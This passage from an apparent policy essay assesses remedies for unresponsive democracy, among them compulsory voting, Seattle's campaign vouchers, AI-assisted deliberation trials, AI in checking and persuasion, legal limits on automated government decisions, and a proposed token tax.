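Parties neglect groups that rarely vote, like the renters in the earlier example, so another remedy is to make voting compulsory. Australia did this for national elections in 1924, and turnout rose from about 60% in 1922 to 91% in 1925. Anthony Fowler's *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (2013) compares Australian states, which had adopted the rule at different times. Compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of the vote by 7 to 10 points. Pension spending also grew relative to similar countries after the national rule began.

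In Austria, by contrast, compulsory voting raised turnout from about 80% to 90% but had no effect on government spending, Mitchell Hoffman, Gianmarco León and María Lombardi found in *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (2017). Fewer Austrians had been staying at home, and those the law brought to the polls seem to have been less interested in politics, so parties had less to gain by courting them.

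Compulsory voting raises turnout only while the law is in force. In Flanders, about 64% of voters took part in the local elections of October 2024, the first without compulsory voting, compared with more than 90% six years earlier. Compulsory voting is the best-tested way to raise turnout, but it cannot widen the choice voters have. If every party fears how the same bond investors will react, requiring people to vote gives them no more control over the budget.

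To change who pays for campaigns, Seattle has since 2017 sent each eligible resident four $25 vouchers to give to local candidates who accept limits on private donations. Most party subsidies reward success at the last election, but vouchers let money follow current support, so a newcomer who becomes popular can get funding without waiting for the next election.

In *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding* (2022), Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle's council elections with those in similar cities. They estimated that Seattle's campaign vouchers increased the number of donors by about 350% and the number of candidates by 86%, and made incumbents less likely to win. But fewer than one resident in ten has used the vouchers in any election. Those who do tend to be older and richer than the average voter, though less so than cash donors.

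Vouchers also cannot stop companies from spending independently. Amazon put about $1.5 million into Seattle's 2019 council elections through a business group, whose candidates lost five of the seven races. That suggests candidates who used vouchers could win despite such spending, although the publicity about Amazon's money may also have helped them. In August 2025 voters renewed the property tax that pays for the programme.

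### Deliberation by machine

The French convention cost €6.7 million, or nearly €45,000 per member. Researchers have started to test whether AI could let far more people deliberate for much less. They are building on the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024).

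In a trial in Britain, people in groups of about five each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might endorse, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticized the draft with the best predicted rankings overall, and the system revised it. Members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and afterwards agreed with one another more than before.

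This is a modest success at writing compromises. It may not count as deliberation, because the participants never spoke to one another. Someone who changes her mind after arguing with a neighbour has learned how that neighbour lives, which she might not learn from a well-worded statement.

A larger trial in early 2025 involved a real public decision. Officials in Warren County, Kentucky, asked people in and around the city of Bowling Green what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part online, submitting about 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes on them. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted the results. More than half of the ideas won at least 80% approval, but agreement is easier when nobody has to choose which ideas go unfunded, and the participants were volunteers, not a random sample. The county was also free to ignore the results,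 as France's government had been.

### Cheaper checking and cheaper persuasion

AI may also help citizens monitor politicians. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, argues that anyone could soon use software to compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with earlier statements, which would give politicians less reason to mislead people. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which researching political questions with AI made people better at telling true statements from false ones. An ordinary internet search helped about as much, so AI's benefit is mainly that it saves time.

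His other example is Rosie, software that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Rosie can examine far more receipts than volunteers could, but it can't make anyone repay the money. Keane's watchdogs have the same weakness, and better software won't fix it. Page also describes how governments could use AI to watch citizens. East Germany's secret police needed roughly one employee or informant for every 60 people, and AI would largely remove the need for so many.

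The political scientist David Altman worries about direct democracy in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) because he expects AI to make it much cheaper to draft a ballot initiative, find people to sign it and persuade voters to pass it. He imagines a secretive group in 2029 using thousands of fake online personas to win a vote on mass deportation with 58%. He calls this future "Automated Plebiscites" and prefers "Augmented Deliberation", which he would encourage by marking AI-generated content, building AI platforms in the public interest and requiring independent audits.

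Altman's evidence for his scenario is thin. He lists the 2016 Brexit referendum among his early warnings, but it took place years before AI could produce convincing personas. He says only that a fake recording "potentially" affected Slovakia's close election in 2023. Better evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

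Page and Altman could both be right, because the same software helps people both check claims and invent them. But citizens would have to choose to check, while a campaign can send its messages to everyone. Page says his hopeful scenario requires that AI serve each user and that companies have little influence over what it tells them.

A long delay before the vote might protect initiatives better than marking AI content, since a determined campaign could evade the marks. Swiss campaigners have 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures, and the government and parliament then usually take years to respond before voters decide. Software can speed up signature collection, but the delay that follows still gives opponents time to respond.

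### Limits on automated government

None of these trials deals with software that gradually takes over officials' decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, and governments have made a partial start by listing their AI systems. The American government's 2024 inventory included more than 1,700 uses of AI, but such a list reveals little about how many decisions software makes. Suppose an agency has ten systems, nine of which summarize documents while the tenth settles 900,000 of the agency's million claims each year. The inventory would show ten uses, but voters would need to know that software settles 90% of the claims. No government appears to publish the share of its decisions made by software.

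Legal limits on delegating decisions to software have gone further. Since 2017, German law has allowed a fully automated administrative decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Canada's federal government requires a person to make the final decision when the effects are most serious. The German rule protects popular control better because it requires a public, reversible choice before software can make the decisions. Both rules leave a large gap, since an official can satisfy them by approving every recommendation in a few seconds.

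The United States has relied more on advice. In a 2022 document, the Biden administration proposed that people should know when automated systems make decisions about them and be able to opt out. Neff (2025) points out in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* that neither this document nor the executive order that followed set binding rules to make companies' AI tools answerable to the public. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

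The most ambitious remedy is a token tax, which no government appears to have tried. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge by the token. *Position* proposes a percentage surcharge on those sales. The revenue would go to the country where people use the model, even if the computers are elsewhere. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens from outside the model, apply a typical rate if that failed, and examine the system's internal records as a last resort. The paper presents this as a research agenda.

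To avoid discouraging investment, the proposal would tax only final consumption and exempt sales between businesses. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would apparently owe nothing under this tax, even though the paper defends such taxes as a way to stop the tax system from favoring machines over workers.

Even a well-designed token tax would do more for the government's budget than for its citizens' power. A state funded by token taxes would resemble one funded by oil, with money to spend and less need for anyone's work. It could pay the revenue directly to citizens, as Alaska has done with part of its oil wealth since 1982, but they would still depend on politicians to keep paying. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the yearly dividend by about half, to $1,022. Two years later voters elected a governor who had promised to pay it in full, but the legislature did not return to the old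 formula. In 2025 each resident received $1,000.
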